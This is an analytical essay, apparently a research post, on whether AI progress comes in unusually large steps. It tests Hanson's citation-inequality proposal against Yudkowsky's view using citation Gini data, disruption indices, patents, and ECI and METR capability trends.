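How much this weakens the test depends on how much of the inequality in citations comes from the size of advances. Suppose that size and everything else contribute independently to the logarithm of citations, so that their variances add up to the usual 1.3. If size accounts for half of that, a field where the variance from size is twice as large would have a σ² of 1.95, which is higher than in any of the original 14 fields. If size accounts for only a tenth, the same field would have a σ² of 1.43 and look ordinary. Nobody knows the true proportion because, as Traag stresses, the quality of research can't be observed directly.

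Hanson told AI Impacts that people think of mathematics as a field with a few powerful core results, but that by citations it is no lumpier than other fields. He took this as a reason to doubt the popular picture. It could also mean that citations don't reflect a real difference, and in the same interview he allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense". There is some evidence of such variation outside academic research. A few inventions accounted for a much larger share of the returns in some of Scherer and Harhoff's collections than in others. But the collections differed in much besides their field, so they only partly provide the evidence Hanson asked for.

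### Unpublished work

Several of Hanson's readers objected that citations miss secret research. Firms have strong reasons to hide their most valuable methods, and one reader mentioned algorithmic trading as a branch of computing where little becomes public. If the largest advances are the most worth hiding, published papers will make a field's progress look smoother than it is.

Hanson replied that the people who called recent machine learning rapid or lumpy were pointing to published results, so there must be enough of these to test. This is a good answer to anyone who cites AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in detail. It doesn't answer someone who expects the decisive advance to be kept secret, and it weakens as leading developers withhold more. Secrecy also matters most for Hanson's own concern, since a team can hardly stay far ahead by using an idea its rivals have read about.

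### What each result would show

If researchers found that citations were far more unequal in machine learning than in other fields, using the same publication years, counting periods and treatment of uncited papers, they would still have to check whether the difference came from how they defined the field. Suppose machine learning consisted of two equally large subfields, each with the usual σ² of 1.3, and papers in one had four times as many citations on average as papers in the other. The combined σ² would be about 1.8, which equals the highest value among the original 14 fields.

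The choice of journals or conferences can also distort the result. *Statistical validation of a global model* (Stringer, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, 2010) found that citations clearly departed from a lognormal curve in only 30 of 2,184 journals, but a lognormal curve can have any width. Golosovsky found that the citation curves for physics papers in *Science*, *Physical Review Letters* and the *Journal of Applied Physics* had different shapes, because the first two journals select papers with high fitness. A sample from the most selective machine-learning conferences would therefore be a poor match for all the papers in another field.

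If the difference remained after these checks, it would be good evidence that a few papers had an unusually large influence on later machine-learning research. It would also count against the idea that citations follow rank alone, since every field has the same ranks. It would not show that performance had jumped or that any team had gained a long lead.

A finding that machine learning's citations are ordinary would support Hanson, but less strongly than a finding that they are unusual would count against him. Suppose a much lumpier field would show unusual citations half the time, and an ordinary field would show them a tenth of the time. Someone who initially gave machine learning a 30% chance of being much lumpier should raise that to about 68% if its citations are unusual and lower it to about 19% if they are ordinary. If citations are a poorer guide, and a much lumpier field would show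 unusual ones only a fifth of the time, ordinary citations would lower the estimate only to about 28%.

A negative result also would not rule out a future change. One reader argued that AI progress might become lumpy only after AI could improve itself, in which case ordinary citations would show only that it had not yet reached that point. Hanson answered that anyone who treats AlphaGo Zero as evidence of the new lumpiness is claiming that AI has already passed some such threshold. That reply addresses Yudkowsky, who used AlphaGo Zero as evidence, but not someone who predicts lumpiness only in later systems.

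On 27 March, Hanson added that data on patent values and patent citations might be more directly relevant, and asked whether these are more unequal in computing and AI than in other fields. A patent's value measures the size of an advance more closely than its citations do, because a buyer can pay a hundred times as much for a better invention, while an author can only cite it once. But value also depends on the size of the market, so a comparison between fields would have to account for that.

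## Citations and patents in computer science and AI

No one appears to have published the exact comparison Hanson proposed, between machine-learning papers and papers of the same age from many other fields. Similar studies suggest that citations in computer science were somewhat more unequal than usual even before deep learning, and have become more unequal since 2017. Causes other than the size of AI's advances could explain both findings.

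### Computer science before deep learning

In *The skewness of computer science*, Franceschet (2009) counted the citations that about 18,000 papers from 1999 had received by August 2009. Half of the papers came from journals in six branches of computer science, and artificial intelligence had the most journals of the six. The rest came from conferences, which matter more in computer science than in most sciences. The database could not retrieve all of a subject's conference papers, so he used those with an author in one of ten leading research countries.

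The table compares his results with the common citation curve, a lognormal with a σ² of 1.3, after adding the share of uncited papers he found.

| | Journals | Conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 9,140 | 9,013 |
| Average citations | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Median citations | 4 | 0 |
| Papers with no citations | 21% | 56% |
| Gini coefficient | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Gini coefficient on the common curve | 0.67 | 0.82 |
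| Citations held by the top papers | Top 7%: over half | Top 3%: over half |
| The same on the common curve | Top 7%: 42% | Top 3%: 36% |

Citations in both groups were more unequal than the common curve predicts. Differences in the papers' ages cannot explain this, because every paper dates from the same year. But Franceschet combined the six branches without adjusting for their different citation rates, which makes citations look more unequal than they are within each branch.

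Mixing branches with different citation rates could explain the whole difference for the journals. Among papers with at least one citation, the Gini coefficient was about 0.66, which matches a lognormal with a σ² of 1.8. A fourfold gap in citation rates between two halves of an otherwise ordinary field would be enough to produce this. Citation rates did vary a lot. The average 1999 paper in *Communications of the ACM* had 22 citations, while the average in *IEEE Computer* was about 10. However, citations in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* alone were almost as uneven as in all the journals together, so the mixing of branches may be only part of the explanation.

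Citations are similarly unequal among a university's papers, which also come from many fields. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* gives an average Gini of 0.67 for the papers that a university or institute publishes in one year, with a standard deviation of 0.10. *Inequality in Societies, Academic Institutions and Science Journals* (Ghosh, Chattopadhyay and Chakrabarti, 2014) gives an average of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The figure of 0.73 for computer-science journals is within one standard deviation of both averages.

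The unequal distribution of citations among conference papers is harder to explain away. The Gini among cited papers was about 0.73, which corresponds to a σ² of 2.4. One paper had 2,707 citations, or 7% of the total, but removing it would lower the Gini for all conference papers, including uncited ones, only from 0.88 to about 0.87. If the mixing of different conferences were the whole cause, half of the cited papers would need about eight times as many citations on average as the other half. That is a large gap, though conferences vary widely in quality.

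The most-cited papers show the same difference between journals and conferences. Franceschet found that the top 4% of journal papers and the top 3% of conference papers each followed a power law. Within these groups, journal papers with twice as many citations were about 3.5 times as rare, while conference papers with twice as many were only about 2.6 times as rare. *Universality of Citation Distributions for Academic Institutions and Journals* also gives a figure of about 3.5 for universities.

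These results matter for Hanson's test because machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. A comparison of their recent conference papers with chemistry journal articles could show a large difference that already existed in 1999, long before deep learning. The results don't show whether machine learning itself has changed since then.

### The rise after 2017

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. For each year from 2012, they measured how unequally that year's citations were distributed among computer-science papers. The Gini coefficient was about 0.60 until 2017, then rose to 0.69 before falling slightly. If the citations were lognormally distributed, that rise would correspond to an increase in σ² from about 1.4 to about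 2.1.

Research topics also became more concentrated. Lu and colleagues picked out the ten most distinctive words in each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient for how often each word appeared. The coefficient had stayed near 0.26 since 1990, but rose to 0.33 in the eight years after 2017. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to more than 55%. Researchers moved between AI, computer systems and theory 918,862 times, and 54% of those moves were into AI.

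Lu and colleagues attribute these changes to three breakthroughs: AlexNet in 2012, the transformer in 2017, and large language models. In their account, each was more capable than the last and drew more of the field towards it. They treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. They counted an idea as new when it first appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as inactive after three years without meeting that standard. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet and again after the transformer, then declined each time. The number of active ideas levelled off and then fell below the expected ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. A similar downturn may have begun for language models, but Lu and colleagues say it is too early to be sure.

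If this account is right, AI has had three advances in 14 years large enough to redirect a whole field, which looks like lumpy progress. The evidence is weaker than the account suggests, however. Lu and colleagues chose the breakthroughs first and divided the history at those dates. They then fitted a curve with six adjustable parameters to each period. The period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values, so a curve that flexible would fit almost any data. A word is also more likely to appear in ten papers when the field publishes more, so growth alone can create new "ideas". The last two breakthroughs are also not independent, since large language models are built on the transformer.

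AlexNet appeared in 2012 and started the deep learning boom, but the concentration of topics did not change that year. Either AlexNet was a smaller advance than its reputation suggests, or topic concentration is a measure that misses some large breakthroughs. Citations can't show which is true, because the citation series starts in 2012 and has no earlier years for comparison.

### The same cycle in biology

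Lu and colleagues also looked for the cycle in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. This is their only comparison with another field, and it concerns ideas rather than citations. They found two waves of new ideas. The first came with cryo-electron microscopy, which produces images of frozen molecules, and the second with AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures. The first wave was clearly larger. AlphaFold introduced fewer new ideas but revived many old ones, probably because it let biologists return to proteins whose structures they had been unable to determine.

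This comparison favours Hanson in two ways. It shows that a burst of new ideas followed by a decline also occurs outside AI, and that this can happen without a single large step. Cryo-electron microscopy had no one founding paper. Researchers had been developing it since the 1970s, and better detectors and image processing made it precise enough for wide use in the 2010s. Since the pattern can follow either a sudden advance or decades of accumulated improvements, it cannot be used to tell which one occurred.

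### Why this is not yet Hanson's test

Hanson's test requires comparing papers of the same age, but Lu and colleagues counted each year's citations to papers of every age. Suppose every paper receives two citations in its first year, eight in its third, and no others. Every paper ends up with ten citations, so papers of the same age are cited equally. But in any one year, half of the cited papers receive two citations and half receive eight, which gives a Gini coefficient of 0.3. A change in the mix of ages, or in how quickly papers gain citations, could therefore raise the yearly Gini even if the advances had not changed.

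Lu and colleagues also left out papers that received no citations in the year. Suppose 60% of papers went uncited in 2017 and 50% at the peak. Including them would make the Gini 0.84 in 2017 and 0.845 at the peak, so nearly all of the increase would disappear. If the uncited share had instead stayed at 60%, the Gini would have risen from 0.84 to about 0.88.

The figures cover all of computer science, so they may reflect a growing citation gap between AI and the rest of the field. AI's larger share of papers would have had little effect by itself. Suppose AI papers always had three times as many citations as other papers, and citations were equally uneven within each group. The gap between the groups would add 0.29 to σ² when AI made up 40% of papers and 0.30 when it made up 55%. A widening gap could matter much more. If AI papers had gone from having as many citations as other papers to having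 about five times as many, that would account for the entire rise, without any change in inequality within AI.

Lu and colleagues also define AI very broadly. Their list of AI topics includes QR codes, fuzzy logic, currency recognition and image encryption. Many of these have little to do with the research that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about.

The most important gap is that Lu and colleagues give no citation Gini for physics, economics or any other field. If citations in those fields became just as concentrated after 2017, the rise in computer science's Gini would not make AI unusual.

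### Fashion, newcomers and outside users

Citations can become more concentrated because researchers all move to the same topic. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how this happened in AI, using 45 interviews and 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences. In the 1990s and 2000s, several families of machine-learning methods performed about equally well, and each was popular for a time. From 2013, papers on deep learning multiplied while research on the other methods stagnated.

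Koch and Peterson argue that no major intellectual advance caused this change. AlexNet had nearly the same design as LeNet, a network Yann LeCun built in 1989. But AlexNet's developers could train it on graphics chips, which let them increase the network's size from about 10,000 parameters to 60 million. Deep learning then benefited from larger datasets and faster chips in a way that rival methods could not.

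AI researchers' use of benchmarks to judge one another's work strengthened the trend. A benchmark is a shared test on which every program gets a score, and Koch and Peterson say good scores became almost a requirement for publication. The safest way to get one is to take the best existing program and improve it slightly. Everyone who does so cites the paper that introduced that program, so the paper can collect thousands of citations even if its program was only slightly better than the alternatives.

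Researchers adopted deep learning because it performed much better on the tests they cared about, so its popularity is some evidence of a real advantage. A method can also be a large practical advance without being a new idea, so whether AlexNet was a large step depends on whether its larger network and faster chips count as part of it. If they do, the step was large, but rivals could copy it as soon as they bought the same chips.

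Newcomers may add to the concentration of citations, because someone who has just moved into AI from another part of computer science probably knows the famous papers best and cites them first. Reviewers may be less able to correct this than before. Lu and colleagues found that, across 73,089 reviews from 2017 to 2025, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale, at both AI and non-AI conferences.

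Computer science grew for decades before 2017 while its topics stayed about equally concentrated, so growth alone does not explain the rise in concentration since then. An unusually large advance would explain it, but a popular new approach that attracts newcomers would explain it equally well.

### Papers that use AI in other sciences

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) directly compare AI papers with others, though this is not the comparison Hanson asked for. They used a language model to search 41.3 million papers and identified 310,957 that apply AI to biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science or geology. Citations were distributed more unequally among these papers, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754, than among the rest, with 0.690.

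The study deliberately excluded computer science and mathematics, where most new AI methods appear, so its result is about the users of AI rather than its inventors. A biologist who uses an ordinary neural network to sort images of cells has made no advance in AI, but the resulting paper still counts as one that uses AI. Papers that use AI are also newer on average, because their share of all papers rose about elevenfold in geology and 52-fold in biology between 1980 and 2025. A fair comparison would therefore have to match papers by age.

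These users could still affect the figures for computer science. Lu and colleagues' study uses the OpenAlex database, whose yearly counts include citations from every field. As more biologists and chemists adopt AI, they are likely to cite the few standard papers that introduced their tools. The most famous computer-science papers would then gain citations even if computer scientists cited them no more than before. Market size affects the value of a patent in a similar way.

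The published Gini coefficients are close together, but they measure different things:

| Source | Papers | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Franceschet | Computer-science journals, 1999 | 0.73 |
| Franceschet | Computer-science conferences, 1999 | 0.88 |
| Lu and colleagues | Computer science, papers of all ages cited in a given year | 0.60 rising to 0.69 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | All papers from one university in one year | 0.70 |
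| Hao and colleagues | Natural-science papers that use AI | 0.75 |
| Hao and colleagues | Other natural-science papers | 0.69 |

Apart from the conference papers, nothing in this list looks extreme. This mildly supports Hanson, but none of the rows covers recent machine-learning research separately.

### Disruptive papers

Researchers have also tried to measure how far a paper replaces earlier work, rather than how often others cite it. Their usual measure, the disruption index, divides later papers into those that cite only the new paper (A), those that cite both it and its references (B), and those that cite only its references (C):

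disruption = (A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

The index is 0.4 if 60 later papers cite only the new paper, 20 cite both the new paper and the older work, and 20 cite only the older work. It is 1 when every later paper cites only the new one, and −1 when every later paper cites both.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited Reference*, argue that the index shows whether a paper has replaced its most cited reference, as light bulbs replaced candles. It does not measure the size of an advance, so a field with a few very disruptive papers has not necessarily progressed in large steps. Suppose a new image-recognition program beats the previous best by 1% every year, and everyone then cites only the newest. Each paper would score close to 1, even though progress was smooth. A large advance that builds on an older design, as AlexNet did, would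 lose points whenever later authors cited both the advance and the older design.

*What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (2023) describes an analysis of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents in which average disruption scores fell steadily in every discipline. The review stresses that researchers must understand the index's limitations before interpreting such results. If the decline is real, comparing recent AI papers with older physics papers would make AI look less disruptive than it is for its time.

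*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) applies the index to AI papers, but compares universities with companies rather than AI with other fields. Lin and colleagues have released scores for 49 million journal articles published between 1800 and 2024, so comparing fields would now be fairly easy. But the comparison would leave out conference papers, where much of machine learning research is published.

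### Patents

Hanson's question of whether patents are more unequal in computing and AI than in other fields also seems to have no published answer. Returns on ordinary inventions are already so uneven that returns on AI patents would have to be extremely uneven to stand out.

Chance would make patent values hard to compare. Suppose returns follow a power law with an exponent of 0.8, which is within the range Silverberg and Verspagen estimated. Two dollars of return picked at random from a large collection of patents would come from the same patent about a fifth of the time on average, however many patents the collection contained. Two similar collections could therefore look very different by luck alone. It would be safer to compare the spread of the logarithms of value, or the estimated exponents, than the share of value held by the top few patents.

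Patent citations are less erratic, since their exponent is about 3 to 5, and there are far more data on them. *Dimensions* (2023), a technical paper on the research database of the same name, describes a fast way to calculate the disruption index that also works for patents. A researcher could compare the citations of AI patents with those of other patents from the same year. If the exponent for AI were below 2 while most technologies stayed above 3, AI would clearly stand out.

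Patents are also an incomplete measure of AI progress. A company may publish a new training method without patenting it, or keep it secret because it would be hard to prove that a rival was using it. The most valuable AI patents may be too young to have earned much. An ordinary result for patents would therefore be weaker evidence for Hanson than an ordinary result for papers, at least for the period when leading laboratories published most of their work.

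### A study that could settle the question

OpenAlex has the data needed for Hanson's test. It covers both journals and conferences and records each paper's citations by year. Its citation counts are reliable only from 2012, so a study could use papers from 2012 to 2020. It could count citations over the five calendar years after publication, a period that Waltman and his co-authors found long enough. These dates would include AlexNet, the transformer and GPT-3, but not later language models.

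The study would need about 100 comparison fields, including some that grew as fast as machine learning and some that also rely on conferences, such as databases and computer networks. Structural biology would be a good choice because it had well-known breakthroughs in the same years. The researchers should define machine learning in at least two ways, once by topic and once by conference, because existing lists can group conferences oddly. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, for example, lists ICML, a general machine-learning conference, under computer vision.

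Researchers should divide each paper's citations by the average for its subfield, year and publication type, so that mixing groups does not create false inequality. The main statistic should be the share of these rescaled scores that goes to the top 1% of papers, which is about 12% on the common curve. Researchers should also report σ² for the cited papers and the share of papers with no citations. Surveys, datasets and software tools attract many citations without being advances in method, so it would be worth repeating the calculation without them in every field.

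A sample of 10,000 cited papers would be large enough, since chance would typically change the estimate of σ² by only about 0.02, while estimates for ordinary fields range from 1.0 to 1.8. It is harder to find out whether citations reflect the size of an advance at all.

Machine learning allows an unusual check on whether citations reflect the size of an advance, because so many of its papers report scores on shared benchmarks. Researchers could compare the logarithm of each paper's improvement over the previous best score with the logarithm of its later citations. The squared correlation would show how much of the variation in citations is associated with the size of the improvement. The citation test would be informative if that share were about a half, but not if it were a tenth. This check would miss papers whose value lies in something other than a higher score.

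Hanson's prediction would fail if machine learning ranked among the top five of the 100 fields in most years, and stayed there in a comparison limited to fast-growing fields. If it dropped to the middle in the second comparison, growth and fashion would better explain its high overall rank. A high rank would be stronger evidence against the prediction if machine learning had ranked lower before 2012. Researchers could check this with older Web of Science data. Several high rankings in a row would be only slightly stronger evidence than one, because a field's citation pattern tends to persist from year to year.

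If machine learning stayed in the middle half of the ranking throughout, and the benchmark check had shown citations to be a fair guide, the result would count against Yudkowsky's view. He could no longer point to the published research of the 2010s as a sign that AI was already advancing in unusually large steps. A rank between those two ranges should give neither man much reason to change his view.

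## Jumps in measured AI capability

Test results are more direct evidence of how fast AI systems improve than citations to papers about them. If AI advances in unusually large steps, the frontier (the best performance any system has reached by a given date) should stay fairly flat between a few releases and jump at each one.

### Two measures of general progress

Most benchmarks don't last long enough to show a trend. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, after which the best models all score too well for the test to separate them. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number per model. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that links a model's general capability to its expected score:

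expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the steepness of the curve. Epoch estimates all three from all the scores together, so it can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link their benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the AI company Anthropic, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

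A ten-point gain on Epoch's index is meant to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the shape of the curve Epoch chose, so comparisons between early and late steps rest partly on an assumption. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, the other main measure.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly in software, and has models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve of each model's success rate against task length. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its curve shows a 50% success rate.

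### The record steps on the ECI

The table lists every model that set a new ECI record between March 2023 and June 2026, based on data Epoch AI downloaded in September 2026. The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because they define the scale.

| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – |
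| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | – | 1.2 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 |
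| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | – | 2.5 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 |
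| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 |

Two of the 17 steps, those to OpenAI's o1-mini and o1, are much larger than the rest and together make up 35% of the total rise. Both came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, which it trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released o1-mini on the same day as o1-preview, an early version of o1 that scored 135.8.

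That share is about what steps of random size would produce. If someone cuts a line at 16 random points, the two longest of the 17 pieces contain 35% of the line on average, the same as the two largest ECI steps. The Gini coefficient of the pieces averages 0.47, slightly above the 0.42 of the ECI steps. The largest of the three gains in Elo rating between the four AlphaGo versions was 55% of the total, similar to the 61% average for the largest of three random pieces.

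The result changes if o1-mini and o1 count as one step, which is reasonable because they used the same approach and came out about three months apart. A single piece containing 35% of the line would then appear in only about 3% of random cuts, or 5% if small follow-ups such as GPT-5 Pro are also merged with the models before them. These percentages overstate the evidence for large steps, because nobody proposed the merger before seeing the scores. They also compare AI progress only with chance, and progress in other technologies may be more or less even than random cuts.

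### How many years each step was worth

To convert these steps into years, we need an earlier trend, and the ECI has three plausible ones. The first runs from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It is probably too flat, because GPT-4 was itself well ahead of its predecessors. The second starts a year earlier with GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6 in the extended data used in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The third is Epoch's own line through the record-setting non-reasoning models, which kept improving until early 2025.

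| Earlier trend | Points a year | o1-mini's lead over the trend | o1's lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |
| Models without reasoning, to February 2025 | 6.4 | 0.6 years | 1.3 years |

At the pace since then, about 14 points a year, o1-mini's entire gain equals less than six months of progress. GPT-4.5 provides a check that doesn't depend on a trend line. OpenAI released it in February 2025, five and a half months after o1-mini, using the older approach without reasoning. It scored 137.6, above o1-mini but still below o1.

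The extended data also contain larger steps from before 2023. GPT-3.5 scored 8.7 points above the previous record, and GPT-4 raised the record by another 7.2 points a year later. Starting the count at GPT-4 leaves out what may have been the two largest steps of the period. But the early estimates are very uncertain. The interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, and the interval for the previous record runs from 94 to 127.

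### Measurement error and release dates

Most of the record steps are too small to distinguish from error. Only two of the 17 new records, o1-mini and o1, have a 90% interval entirely above the previous record's. The table is therefore good evidence that those two models were real advances, but weak evidence about the relative sizes of the other steps, some of which may not have been advances.

The measured size of a jump also depends on the release dates assigned to models. Google released one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024 and a better one that September. Epoch's earlier analysis combined them under the May date with a score of 132.3, which made o1-mini's gain only 4.1 points. The newer table lists them separately, which raises the gain to 6.6 points.

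Dating models by announcement instead of release would make progress look lumpier. OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until the following April. If we use announcement dates and assume that the released model was the one announced, the frontier made nearly half of its total gain, 17 points, in about a hundred days. Users got those improvements in three stages over seven months, but people inside OpenAI could have had them sooner.

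Benchmark scores can also mislead. Epoch warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, so that scores exaggerate a model's general ability, while safety measures can lower scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how Claude Fable 5 handed some sensitive requests to an older model. This happened on about 8% of the tasks in one composite index. Evaluators had to choose between testing the new model alone and testing the product customers would get.

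### A jump and a faster pace

The frontier kept rising quickly after o1, so the two large steps don't account for the whole change. Excluding those steps, it gained 3.0 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 13.4 points a year from o1 to Claude Fable 5. New records came about 2.4 times as often in the later period, and each raised the frontier by nearly twice as much on average.

A faster rate that lasts for a year and a half is an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also tested for a jump. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each predicted later results. On three of the measures, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly steepening curves also predicted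 well, so the evidence for a jump is weaker than the evidence for faster progress.

Epoch's earlier analysis fitted two lines that had to meet, so it could not show a jump. The best fit put the change in April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, five months before the first reasoning model appeared. That date may be a product of the method, because connected lines fitted to a sudden gain will steepen before the gain occurs. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3.1 times.

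If both a jump and an acceleration occurred, the acceleration has added more to scores. In September 2024, Epoch's line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above its line for other models. By June 2026, it was about 18 points above an extension of that line, so roughly three quarters of the gap came from faster improvement. This assumes that models without reasoning would have kept improving at their old rate.

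The faster pace may not apply to everything AI can do. The fourth measure, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of earlier results, too little to detect most changes in pace. The three measures that did show acceleration depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch cautions that progress may have been slower in work that is harder to check.

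A jump followed by faster progress would not make AI unusual, since Grace found that the two often came together in other technologies.

### METR's time horizons

METR's results look smoother than the ECI. The data published with Epoch's earlier analysis include 13 record-setting models, from GPT-4, with a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with 4.8 hours. An exponential curve fitted to these models doubles every 5.7 months and accounts for 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. No model is more than four months ahead of the curve.

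Almost any series of records that grows 54-fold will follow a rising curve fairly well, so a close fit like this is not very informative. The first and last models are the furthest above the curve, and most of those in between are below it. Steadily accelerating progress would produce that pattern, and Epoch estimates that METR's trend became 40% faster in October 2024.

The steps in METR's time horizon don't match those on the ECI. o1-preview lengthened the record horizon by only 19%, and o1 by 33%. Together they account for 11% of the horizon's growth, measured in doublings, whereas o1-mini and o1 account for 35% of the ECI's rise. The largest step in the horizon came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which more than doubled the record but added only 1.2 points to the ECI. A comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* suggests that the measures differ because a higher ECI score requires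 progress on several benchmarks that are hard for other models, whereas a longer horizon requires more consistent success on long coding tasks. The first reasoning models may have been a large step in solving hard problems but a modest one in completing long projects.

That would make the 2024 jump less general than the ECI suggests. But the evidence is mixed. Epoch's two-line model, which includes an initial jump, performed best on three measures, and one of them was METR's horizon. Epoch used a newer version of METR's data for that test.

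METR's latest results are too uncertain to settle the question. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon runs from about 1.8 to 20 hours. If the true value were at the top of that range, the model would have been a further year ahead of the curve, and nobody could have told from the central estimate. METR's more recent estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is "at least 16 hours", and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If horizons now double every four months, a model with a true horizon of 64 hours would be eight months further ahead than one with a horizon of 16 hours, but METR's tasks could not reliably distinguish the two.

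### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

People disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a jump. Anthropic said the model could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI progress, judged from its position on the ECI that it was close to the existing trend. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found it well above the trend on hacking and computer security tasks.

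Marcus's reading is hard to check because Epoch's public tables contain no ECI score for Mythos Preview. The nearest substitute is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released two months later. It scored half a point above the trend for its release date, equivalent to about two weeks of progress. That supports the view that Anthropic's general progress was ordinary, although Fable 5 is a different model with stronger restrictions on sensitive requests.

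Both readings could be correct. Epoch calculates a separate index for computer security and excludes many of its benchmarks from the general ECI. Suppose two of the 50 benchmarks in a general index concern security, and a model is 20 points ahead of trend on those two and on trend for the rest. A simple average would put the model 0.8 points ahead, or about three weeks at the current pace. On security tasks alone, it would be well over a year ahead. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model can receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

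Some evidence of a change comes from outside the laboratory. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 prominent organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview. Selected partners had already been using the model to find and fix flaws. This is good evidence that AI had become useful for this work, but a poor measure of how suddenly it improved, because the total also depends on how many people were searching and how long they waited to publish. The first thorough search of old software is also likely to find flaws that had accumulated over many years.

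An unusually good result may not be the start of lasting faster progress. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the evidence for a new acceleration in the tasks that models carry out independently is a single data point. Todd suggests that an unusually large increase in training compute may have produced it, and that developers may be unable to sustain such increases. In that case, the result would be due more to spending than to a new insight.

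A large advance in hacking has a similar bearing on Hanson's argument to AlphaGo Zero, since both show that a narrow ability can improve suddenly. The hacking advance is more worrying in practice because hacking can do harm even if other abilities have not improved as much. Showing that AI progress was unusually lumpy would also require comparing this advance with earlier ones in security software, such as programs that automatically test software with random inputs.

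### Benchmarks that rise quickly

Single benchmarks show much larger jumps than either general measure. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of interactive puzzles with unfamiliar rules. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best AI score was Claude Opus 4.6's 0.5%. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

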